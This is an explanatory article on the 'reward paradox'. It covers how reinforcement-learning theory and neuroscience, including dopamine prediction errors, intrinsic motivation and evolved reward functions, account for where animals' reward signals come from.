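# Where rewards come from in animals and people: the paradox of reward

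## What do scientists mean by a reward?

In psychology, neuroscience and computer science, a reward is an outcome that makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever led to it. For example, food rewards a hungry rat for pressing a lever, and points reward a game-playing program for winning. Over the past century, researchers have worked out in some detail how rewards shape behaviour, and they have equations that predict how much an animal will learn from one trial to the next. They know much less about where the rewards come from. Learning theory needs a reward signal, but the natural world supplies only sensations. In 2019, the cognitive neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield named this problem the reward paradox. Most of the vocabulary needed to understand it comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science.

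The word "reward" causes trouble because different fields use it for different things. Physiologists usually mean an object, such as a drop of fruit juice. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes rewards as objects that induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. Computer scientists mean a number called the reward signal, a momentary quantity, positive or negative, from which a learner finds out how good an outcome was. The same drop of juice can produce different reward signals, since it may be worth a lot to a thirsty monkey and very little to one that has just drunk its fill.

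### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the standard version in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They call the learner the "agent" and call everything it interacts with the "environment". At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the state of its environment and selects an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a single number, the reward signal, and the loop starts again. Because the number is only a grade and doesn't specify what to do, the agent has to discover which actions earn high rewards.

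One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Each can earns it +1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to come to the rescue, it gets −3. A trip to the charger brings 0. This schedule is the robot's reward function, the rule that assigns a reward signal to each situation or event. The part of a learning system that applies the rule and computes the signal is the critic; in the robot it could be a few lines of code connected to the can bin and the battery gauge. (Engineers also use "critic" for a component that learns to predict reward, which is a different job.)

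The word "environment" is slightly misleading here, because Sutton and Barto count an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of it. They also count the computation of reward as part of the environment, although they presume that it happens inside the body. They do this because the reward function defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The arrow labelled "reward" from environment to agent in a textbook diagram therefore represents a formal division and leaves open what physically produces the reward.

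According to the reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal received over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has too often presupposed this. They point to a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can express a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms, which are the four that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out for rational choice under risk and one more concerning time. The first axiom, completeness, requires a definite ranking, ties included, for every pair of outcomes. Somebody who holds that happiness and justice cannot be ranked against each other therefore has aims that no reward function captures. This restriction hardly matters in experiments with monkeys and juice, but it may matter a good deal for moral aims. Even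 where the hypothesis holds, it is about how goals can be described and is not evidence that a brain contains one master number. It is more likely that many neural systems assess outcomes in parallel and that the theorist's single quantity stands for their combined effect.

### Reward and value

Reward differs from value, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation or action. As Haas writes in *Reinforcement learning*, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not. People still grind beans because grinding leads to coffee, which gives it a high value. Similarly, the can-collecting robot earns no reward for plugging into its charger, but when its battery is low, plugging in may well be the best thing to do.

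Formally, the value of a situation is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(t) = E[\,r(t) + \gamma\, r(t+1) + \gamma^2 r(t+2) + \dots\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward signal and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away contributes 0.81. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference.

From moment to moment, an agent chooses its actions by their value rather than their reward. The reward function is already in place when learning starts, but the agent must learn values from experience and revise them when the world changes. Confusing the two can make a design fail. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Taking the queen should acquire a high value if it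 tends to lead to victory, but it should not itself be rewarded.

### Learning from prediction errors

An agent needs more than closeness in time to learn its values. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed this in the late 1960s, when the natural guess had long been that an animal links any two things that occur close together. For example, a rat first learns that a light precedes food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, again followed by food. The sound occurs just as close to the food as the light does, but when the rat later hears it alone, it behaves as if the sound predicts nothing. The usual explanation for this effect, called blocking, is that the rat already fully expected the food because of the light, so there was no surprise left to learn from.

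Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation in 1972. Their model treated each trial as a single unit and did not represent what happens from moment to moment within it. In the 1980s Sutton and Barto removed that limit with the temporal-difference rule, which adjusts each prediction using the one that follows. Haas borrows Sutton's comparison with weather forecasting. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She can already conclude on Tuesday that Monday's figure was too high and lower it, without waiting until Saturday.

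In symbols, the agent moves from one situation to the next, receives reward *r* on the way, and computes the reward prediction error δ:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{current})$$

The error is the difference between what the agent now has, or now expects, and what it expected before. The agent then shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of that error, the learning rate:

$$V(\text{current}) \leftarrow V(\text{current}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

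In a simple example, a tone always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and nothing follows the juice. The learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. Before any learning, the tone's value is 0. When the juice first arrives, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the tone's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the next trial the juice is partly expected, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the tone's value rises to 0.75.

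| Trial | Tone's value before | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Tone's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The tone produces the errors in the middle column because it comes at unpredictable times. The moment before it keeps a value of about 0, so the arrival of a tone worth 0.75 is better than expected, with an error of 0.75. As training goes on, the error at the juice shrinks towards 0 and the error at the tone grows towards 1, so the surprise moves from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it. If the experimenter withholds the juice on trial 4, the error at the time it was due is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the tone's value drops by half, to 0.4375.

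Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. Once the tone's value has reached 1, the error at the juice is 0. A light that then comes on with the tone gains half of that error, so its value doesn't change.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

A small population of cells deep in the midbrain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger, across large parts of the brain. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded the electrical activity of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) proposed that rises and falls in dopamine activity around its baseline represent errors in the prediction of reward. A year later, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the recordings with the theory's equations.

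In one task a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and got a drop of juice for it. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons gave a short burst of impulses just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on instead and did not respond to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate at the time the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light, even though nothing in the room marked that moment. The burst for an unexpected reward, the lack of change for an expected one and the dip for a missing one match the three signs of δ in the worked example. Each kind of response appeared in only 55 to 80% of the neurons.

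A match in timing shows only correlation. Causal evidence came later from optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can switch them on or off with a laser. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, highlight an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that used Kamin's blocking design. The team activated rats' dopamine neurons when a fully predicted reward arrived, which would normally produce no error. The rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented. Other groups briefly silenced the neurons and got the effects of a negative error. This is strong evidence that dopamine bursts can drive learning, though it does not establish that natural bursts follow the temporal-difference equation in every detail.

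Many of the details are now in dispute. Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but in the same review they suggest that the field will either substantially improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it. One problem is that the error-like pattern is clearest in dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower front part of the brain, and many other dopamine neurons show nothing like it. Another is that dopamine in the accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the simplest version of the theory predicts no error. The theory may be able to account for this climb, because its equation also produces a ramp if value rises ever more steeply as the goal gets closer.

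Evidence that dopamine can signal prediction errors unrelated to reward is harder to reconcile with the idea that it signals reward prediction errors. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, when rewards were introduced later, errors in predicting those too. On this evidence, dopamine does signal prediction errors, but "reward" is too narrow a description of what is being predicted.

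A rival theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), reverses the direction of learning. An animal that meets a meaningful event, such as a reward, looks back for its causes by comparing how strongly it remembers a cue at the time of reward with how strongly it remembers that cue in general. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* applies this theory to the ramps. ANCCR and temporal-difference models differ on when the dip for a missing reward should appear. In temporal-difference models, it should develop along with the response to the cue, or even before it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in February 2026, found that the cue response appeared at about 25 omission trials and the dip at about 107. However, the paper notes that a modified temporal-difference model, in which the animal learns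 the timing of the reward later than the association, might explain the delay.

The debate is unresolved, and some evidence may support the older view. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more when they come without any cue than when they follow a different one, and they took this to favour forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as partly interchangeable, which would have protected the original association.

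The outcome of this dispute matters little for the origin of rewards, because both theories take the reward as given. Schultz and colleagues list "access to a measure of reward value" first among the things a nervous system would need to compute the error, so *r* is an input. If *r* were set to 1 for a drop of salt water, the rule would work just as well, and the learner would come to seek salt water. The monkeys' dopamine neurons did not respond to salt water in the mouth as they did to juice, so something had already distinguished the two, but the equation does not specify what. ANCCR likewise starts from a "meaningful" event without explaining what makes it meaningful. The recordings also do not show whether the bursts relate to the pleasure of the juice or to the motivation to get it, which other experiments can separate.

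### Primary and learned rewards

Most of what people work for, such as money, is rewarding only because of what it leads to. Psychologists call an outcome a primary reward if it is rewarding without first being paired with another reward, and a learned (or secondary) reward if it becomes rewarding through such pairing. Food and water are the usual examples of primary rewards, and the monkey's light is a learned one.

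The temporal-difference rule accounts for learned rewards without modification. Suppose a lamp now comes on shortly before the tone, which is fully trained and has a value of 1. When the tone sounds, no reward signal arrives, so *r* is 0, but the value of the situation rises from 0 to 1. The error is therefore 1, and the lamp's value jumps to 0.5 before the juice appears. In principle the chain can grow longer, and in 1934 Finch and Culler reported conditioning a dog's foreleg movement through five such links. Learned rewards still depend on the original one, so if the juice stops for good, the tone's value decays to 0, and the lamp's follows.

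So the chain has to end in a reward signal that does not come from learned value. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that either a designer or biology must specify the reward function in advance, because it supplies the standard by which learning counts as success, and learning cannot produce its own standard. A system could learn its reward function, but only under a higher-order reward function, whose origin would then need explaining.

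Sripada allows that the line between primary and learned rewards can blur. Nobody is born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. But a child with built-in responses to companionship and athletic skill may encounter both while watching games with a father and friends, and become attached to the team. In Sripada's account, the team itself is then a source of reward signals and no longer just a predictor of good company. If he is right, not every reward has to be innate, but whatever first makes companionship rewarding still does.

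## Why would the world not supply rewards, and is that a paradox?

The learning rules described so far all need a reward signal, and in a laboratory it is easy to forget that something has to produce one. The experimenter delivers a drop of juice, enters it in the equation as *r* = 1 and compares the result with the animal's behaviour. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask what happens where there is no experimenter. Their argument has four steps:

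1. Reinforcement learning assumes that the environment sends the agent a reward signal, through an input channel separate from the one that carries its observations.
2. In nature, nothing outside an animal measures how good or bad the results of its actions are.
3. Animals do not seem to have a sense for reward in addition to sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell.
4. An animal therefore gets only sensations from the world, and has to infer for itself how good they are.

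If this is right, the signal that the theory expects from the environment never arrives. That mismatch is the reward paradox.

The assumption about the environment is explicit in the way researchers write down their tasks. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), a tutorial, characterises the environment by a set of probabilities:

$$p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For an animal in state *s* that takes action *a*, this gives the chance of each combination of next state and reward. So the environment determines both whether pressing a lever releases an apple and how much reward the apple brings. This is a reasonable shorthand when an experimenter controls the lever and keeps the animal hungry, but it is less obviously right for an animal in an orchard.

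### A score and an apple

Juechems and Summerfield use the video game Ms. Pac-Man as an example of a world that does supply rewards. A program learning the game receives the picture on the screen and, separately, the number of points it has just gained, which goes straight into its learning rule. A person playing the game sees only the picture, where the score is a few digits that can reward the player only if the player already cares about them.

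Biting into an apple releases sugars and acids, which act on receptors in the mouth and produce a sweet, slightly sour taste, but it doesn't deliver a numerical reward like the +1 a learning program might receive. The apple also stays in the body as energy and makes the next apple less attractive, whereas a program's points vanish as soon as the learning rule has used them.

Even when someone else hands out rewards, the recipient still has to find them good. A trainer's biscuit reaches the dog as a taste, and a teacher's mark reaches the pupil as ink on paper. Natural selection does not supply rewards either. What an animal does affects how many descendants it leaves, but the animal never receives its fitness as a signal. That outcome emerges over generations, too late to teach the animal whether to eat a particular berry. As Juechems and Summerfield point out, saying that behaviour has evolved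 to maximise reproductive success does not explain how an individual learns which behaviours will raise it.

No animal has evolved a sense organ for reward. A receptor can respond to light because light has a wavelength, and to sugar because sugar molecules have a certain shape, but reward has no such physical signature, because it depends on the animal and the moment. Carrion feeds a vulture but can make a person ill, and a fire that is welcome in January is unpleasant in July. Schultz suggests that an all-purpose reward receptor would have to cover every possible reward at every level of deprivation, and that it may be easier for neurons to extract the information from the existing senses. He considers the nearest thing to reward receptors to be those in the brain, gut and liver that detect such things as glucose, fatty acids and the filling of the intestine. But these detect only physical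 quantities, so a glucose receptor responds to glucose whether or not more of it would benefit the animal.

The claims about nature therefore hold up well. The argument is more vulnerable in its account of what the theory assumes.

### The critic inside the animal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) discussed the problem ten years earlier in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts the critic in the outside world, which they call "seriously misleading" for relating the theory to animals. They credit the point to Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook and a 2004 paper by Barto, Singh and Chentanez, so it is about as old as the modern form of the theory. In their diagram, the "agent" is only the part of an animal that learns and decides. The rest of the animal forms an "internal environment", which contains the critic. Barto (2012) develops the same picture in *Intrinsic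 Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* and warns against equating the agent with a complete organism.

On this account, an apple supplies only chemicals, which stimulate receptors in the mouth. The resulting nerve activity reaches the critic, along with information about the body, such as how full the stomach is. The critic uses these inputs to compute a number, the reward signal, and sends it to the learner, which adjusts its values. The learner therefore gets its reward signal from outside itself through a dedicated channel, as the theory requires, but that channel is inside the nervous system.

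This removes the contradiction, which arose because "agent" referred to two different things. Learning theorists who say that rewards come from outside the agent are describing a learning mechanism, while Juechems and Summerfield are describing a whole animal when they write that nature supplies only sensations. The two groups agree about where rewards arise. Singh and colleagues hold that all rewards are internal, and Juechems and Summerfield conclude that rewards "must be intrinsic, not extrinsic".

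Drawing the agent's boundary inside the animal follows from Sutton and Barto's requirement that an agent be unable to change its reward function at will, so it isn't just a trick to save the theory. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that what the agent knows is irrelevant. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Similarly, a food chemist may understand why quinine tastes bitter, but she can't make it taste sweet by deciding that it should, and if she could, she would have no reason to look for sugar.

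### Exam nerves and vegetarians

Juechems and Summerfield anticipate this reply and find it plausible for hunger. "I am hungry" could be a fact about the learner's surroundings, much like "there is an apple on the table". But they point out that a hamburger may also be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They argue that moods and moral attitudes are harder to treat as properties of the external environment.

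But for the reply to work, moods only have to be external to the learning mechanism, not to the animal, and Barto had already placed similar things outside that mechanism. He counts memories, beliefs and the state of an animal's knowledge as the "informational" side of the internal environment, and hunger as part of the "vegetative" side. He also allows that recalling a memory could trigger a reward signal without any outside event. Sutton and Barto likewise accept states that are "entirely mental or subjective", such as having just been surprised.

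Exam nerves fit this scheme fairly easily. A student cannot stop her heart racing by choosing to, so her learning mechanism has to treat the nerves as given. Moral convictions are harder to place because people form them partly by reasoning and can revise them the same way. If an agent can reason its way to a new conviction and the critic changes as a result, the critic no longer provides a fixed standard for that agent's learning. But a committed vegetarian can't simply decide to stop caring about animals, so her conviction is not under her absolute control either.

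Mathematically, the theory can absorb the example whichever way one sees it. The theorist adds the mood or the conviction to the description of the state and leaves the reward function fixed. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| State of the person eating a hamburger | Reward signal |
|---|---|
| Hungry, calm, no objection to meat | +1 |
| Full, calm, no objection to meat | +0.1 |
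| Hungry, nervous about an exam, no objection to meat | +0.3 |
| Hungry, calm, vegetarian by conviction | −0.5 |

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make a similar technical point about bodily needs. If an animal weighs its needs differently in different contexts, the theorist can include the context in the state. But this works for any numbers. A table that gave the vegetarian +0.5 would be just as legitimate, and nothing in learning theory explains why her entry should be negative. For hunger there is at least a rough explanation, since food does less for a full animal than for a hungry one. It is much less clear what could have set the entry for a conviction that somebody formed at thirty after reading a book.

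The example is also ambiguous, because the conviction may not change how rewarding meat is. A vegetarian might enjoy the smell of a grilling hamburger as much as ever but refuse to eat it because she expects to feel guilty afterwards. The taste would then be as rewarding as before, but eating the hamburger would have less value. Ordinary learning theory can explain that change, though something would still have to make guilt unpleasant.

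### The "reward retina"

Juechems and Summerfield object that supporters of reinforcement learning have called dopamine neurons the "reward retina", as if these cells sensed rewards directly from the environment. They cite Schultz for the label, but he introduces it by saying that rewards have no dedicated receptors. Just as visual processing starts in the retina, a reward retina would be the first stage in the brain at which neurons respond to how rewarding an apple is, regardless of its colour (unless the colour indicates ripeness) and of the movement needed to pick it. These neurons would have to extract the reward from what the ordinary senses deliver, so Schultz already grants that the brain has to work out the reward signal.

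Dopamine neurons are not a good candidate even for this more modest role. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) reports that these neurons receive input from more than 30 areas of the brain, which makes them unlikely to be the first stage of any process. Hamidi and Deacon also cite recent evidence for several independent pathways that carry reward-related information from the body and act upstream of dopamine.

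Another problem is that dopamine activity resembles the prediction error δ more than the reward signal *r*. δ is zero when a reward is exactly as expected, so it doesn't measure the reward itself. *The role of the dorsal raphé nucleus in reward-seeking behavior* describes neurons whose activity is closer to *r*, in the dorsal raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. During an eye-movement task in which some target positions earned more than others, the activity of these neurons reliably reflected the size of the reward whether or not it was expected, although some responded more to large rewards and others to small ones. This doesn't show that the raphe is the source of *r*, because its neurons may receive the result of a valuation made elsewhere.

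### Defining reward by behaviour

We could also try to settle the question by definition. Scientists already define a reward by its effect on behaviour, which Schultz considers necessary because rewards have no physical property in common. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, a review, similarly defines rewards as positive or pleasurable outcomes that people are motivated to obtain and will work for. These definitions help experimenters find out whether something is a reward, but they are circular as explanations. If we say that a rat presses a lever for sugar water because sugar water is rewarding, and we know that it is rewarding only because the rat presses the lever, we haven't explained why the rat presses it.

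Psychologists can make the definition of reward less circular by measuring a reward in one situation and predicting what it will do in another. If sugar water can train a rat to press a lever, it should also train the rat to run through a maze or choose the left-hand door. These predictions could be false, so when they succeed, calling sugar water a reward means more than that it trained the rat to press a lever. These tests still don't explain why sugar water has this effect and sand does not.

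Pleasure is another possible explanation, and Schultz thinks it may be the main reason why most rewards are rewarding. But he doubts that it is always necessary. A monkey in his kind of experiment may receive hundreds of drops of water in a morning, each about 0.1 ml, and he thinks it unlikely that the monkey feels a rush of pleasure at every one. Sugar molecules are also neither pleasant nor rewarding in themselves, so an account that starts from the pleasure of sweetness leaves that pleasure unexplained.

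### Can curiosity replace an outside reward?

Animals and people do many things that nobody rewards them for. Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a separate reward, such as a prize, and intrinsic when somebody does a thing because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. (Juechems and Summerfield use "intrinsic" more broadly, for any reward that arises inside the animal.) Barto describes several classic demonstrations. Harlow and colleagues found in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work on a mechanical puzzle for many hours, and learn to unlatch it, without getting food or water. Rats have crossed electrified grids to explore new places, and monkeys have pressed bars for a chance to look out of a window.

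Barto and his colleagues treat curiosity as a source of primary reward, not a learned reward that animals come to enjoy because exploring has led to food. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, rejects the learned explanation because children explore very soon after birth, before they can have had much opportunity to connect exploring with anything else. Barto also reports that the opportunity to explore keeps its effect without any further reward, whereas a learned reward would fade.

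An experiment that Dember, Earl and Paradise published in 1957 suggests that such a critic would need access to memory. They put rats, one at a time, into a runway shaped like a figure of eight. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a rat running past, and the other had vertical stripes, which give a constantly changing view. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats that started with the vertical stripes rarely switched. In a further experiment with horizontal stripes and plain walls, the rats moved towards the horizontal stripes, so they were not simply drawn to vertical lines. They seem to have grown used to one level of complexity and then preferred a slightly higher one. If so, how rewarding a view is depends on what the animal has already seen. This supports Barto's decision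 to include memory and knowledge in the internal environment, though it does not show that the same arrangement covers moral convictions.

Computer scientists have built similar signals into learning programs. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its predictions. In its simplest form, the signal is

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \text{prediction error before} - \text{prediction error after}$$

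If an agent plays with a latch and its error in predicting the latch falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns 0.2. A latch that it already understands earns nothing. Neither, on average, does random noise, since the agent never gets better at predicting it. Programmers commonly add such a signal to the reward they have already specified, as a curiosity bonus:

$$r = r_{\text{given}} + \beta\, r_{\text{curiosity}}$$

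Here β sets how much curiosity counts. The bonus can speed up learning considerably, but it does not explain where the given reward comes from. Juechems and Summerfield make this objection to most work on intrinsic motivation. Singh and colleagues had already raised it, and added that earlier researchers did not try to explain how the intrinsic rewards came about.

Setting the given reward to zero would not solve the problem either. In 2019, Juechems and Summerfield judged that agents without any external feedback had not yet shown complex behaviour in changing environments like the natural world. Even an agent that fully succeeded at this would be rewarded for a fall in prediction error only because a programmer wrote the subtraction in that order. If the two terms were reversed, it would be rewarded for getting worse at predicting. Something must likewise have made learning rewarding for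 animals. Barto argues, with support from simulations of evolving reward functions, that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree. On his account, eating contributes to reproductive success more directly and more reliably than play does. If so, curiosity needs the same kind of explanation as hunger.

### What sets the critic?

With the critic inside the animal, learning theory no longer contradicts the facts about nature, so what remains is a gap rather than a paradox, as the theory's own proponents acknowledge. The theory doesn't specify where rewards come from. Singh and colleagues describe this as both a strength, because the same methods work with any reward function, and a weakness, because it defers important questions about what reward functions are like. Barto regards it mainly as an advantage, and for engineering he is probably right. Nobody chose a crow's rewards, whereas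 an engineer training a self-driving car knows why she gives it credit for arriving quickly and penalties for breaking traffic laws.

The gap is more serious in the study of animals, because a theorist who is free to choose the reward function can present almost any behaviour as the pursuit of reward. If an animal starves itself next to a full bowl, for example, the theorist can assign a high reward to hunger. Ruling this out requires independent grounds for saying what an animal's critic rewards, and why it rewards that rather than something else. The internal-environment reply indicates where to look for those grounds but does not provide them.

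Evolution may have built the conversion from sensation to reward into the nervous system. Alternatively, reward may be a by-product of getting closer to a goal, either a bodily one, such as a normal temperature, or a learned one, such as becoming a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield favour this second explanation for much of human behaviour.

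## Could evolution have written the reward function?

The evolutionary answer is that, among the ancestors of today's animals, those that found sugar rewarding and bitter poisons unpleasant left more descendants, who inherited the same preferences. But one could explain almost any reward this way. To be stricter, Singh and colleagues defined what makes one reward function better than another and then calculated which is best in some small artificial worlds.

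### The optimal reward function

The framework starts with a learner that has a fixed learning method and a large set of reward functions it might be born with. The researcher gives the learner one of these functions, puts it in an environment drawn at random from those its kind might meet, and measures its fitness after a lifetime of learning to collect reward. The researcher repeats this many times for each reward function, in different environments. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness.

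A longer follow-up paper, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the definition in symbols:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

Here *A* is the learner and *R*<sub>A</sub> is the set of reward functions it could have. *E* is an environment, drawn with probability *P*(*E*), and *h* is the complete history of one lifetime in it. *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime. The two expectations average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime, and "arg max" selects the reward function with the highest average fitness.

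Suppose one reward function leads to 100 meals in a wet valley and 20 in a dry one, while another leads to 70 and 60. If the two valleys are equally common, the functions average 60 and 65 meals, so the second is better overall, although it is worse in the wet valley.

In this scheme, as in nature, the learner receives rewards but never its fitness. The set *R*<sub>A</sub> includes a "fitness-based" reward function, which rewards exactly the events that raise fitness. If fitness is the number of children, for example, this function could give 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. Since the fitness-based function is one of the candidates, the optimal function can never do worse than it. If another function does better, selection can favour animals that find rewards in things that add nothing to fitness directly.

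### Thirst in a world where only food counts

The first simulated world is a 6×6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms connected by gaps. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout a lifetime, but the corners differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieves an agent's hunger for one time step and raises its fitness by 1. Drinking doesn't raise fitness, but an agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. An agent that stays beside the food therefore soon becomes unable to eat it.

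Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These values led to the most eating:

| State of the agent | Reward signal |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
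| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while it is thirsty and 0.01 once it has drunk. The difference, 0.04, is the thirst penalty. (The 1.0 looks odd, since it seems to favour thirst. But a thirsty agent can't eat, so this state arises only when thirst happens to return just after a meal, and the researchers ignored it in calculating the penalty.)

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties helped. Some other functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too seldom because not being thirsty was so rewarding in itself. The best function thus made water rewarding only to the extent that it helped the agent to eat.

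### Opening boxes before there is any food

In the second world, the same grid contains two boxes, again in corners that vary between lifetimes. When an agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step. The agent has to eat any food inside during that step, before it escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. This time the reward could depend on the state of the boxes as well as on hunger, and the search covered 54,000 reward functions.

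In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in the first half of its life. Even so, the best reward function encouraged agents to open boxes from the start. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. When food appeared, agents with this function were already practised at opening boxes and ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based function had to learn that opening a box led to food, so their rate of eating rose gradually.

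Agents with the best function also learned a better way to feed. They ran back and forth between the boxes, which usually took less time than waiting for an open box to close. Agents with the fitness-based function mostly stayed beside one box. As with thirst, the reward could be too strong. Some functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

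Opening boxes was a primary reward, as Barto holds curiosity to be. It could not have become rewarding through pairing with food, because during the first half of life there was no food to pair it with. But the result does not show that curiosity in general would evolve. The programmers had already included the state of the boxes among the things a reward function could use, so the search could find a reward for opening them.

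### Why not reward fitness itself?

Rewarding only meals led to fewer meals in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where the agents died before they finished learning. The researchers accept that a simple fitness-based reward function could eventually produce the best behaviour, given a stable environment, a suitable way of representing it, and a long enough life.

In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent rewarded only for eating gets no immediate reward for drinking. It has to learn the value of water from the food it later eats, through the same chain of predictions that links the lamp to the tone and the tone to the juice. The corners are at least five moves apart, and the agent's learning rule passes value back only one move at a time. An agent also penalized for thirst gets useful feedback as soon as it drinks.

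Mild penalties also encourage exploration. An agent starts by estimating the value of every action as close to 0. If each step it spends hungry gives a reward of −0.01, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries something new. A function that gives 0 for everything except meals cannot produce this effect, which is probably why the simplest fitness-based functions did very badly.

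A third experiment, in the follow-up paper, shows how much can depend on the learner's limitations. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it gets there. It also plans using only its current observations, ignoring where it has recently been.

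| Reward function | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found, for eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating came to expect worms where it had eaten before, and usually got stuck. It did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a novelty term, 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The term is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.98 for one last taken 50 steps ago. The novelty term kept the bird checking all three corridors. A bird that remembered where it had just eaten would presumably have needed a smaller novelty reward, so the best reward function depends on what kind of learner an animal is as well as on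 where it lives.

Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. Someone who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but anyone who knows less does better by wanting intermediate things such as food and sex.

Programmers can reward fitness directly. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving an agent +1 for every living relative, scaled by how closely the relative's genes match its own. This is possible in a simulation because the computer stores every agent's genes. An animal has no such record, so it could at best respond to cues that tend to indicate kinship.

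### What evolution leaves to learning

The simulations also suggest how evolution and learning could divide the work. Thirst prevented eating in every version of the first world, and food always came from boxes in the second. The search built these constant facts into the reward function. The locations of the water and the boxes changed between lifetimes, so a fixed reward for visiting the north-east corner would have been useless to most agents. Each agent had to learn the locations for itself, and stored them in its values.

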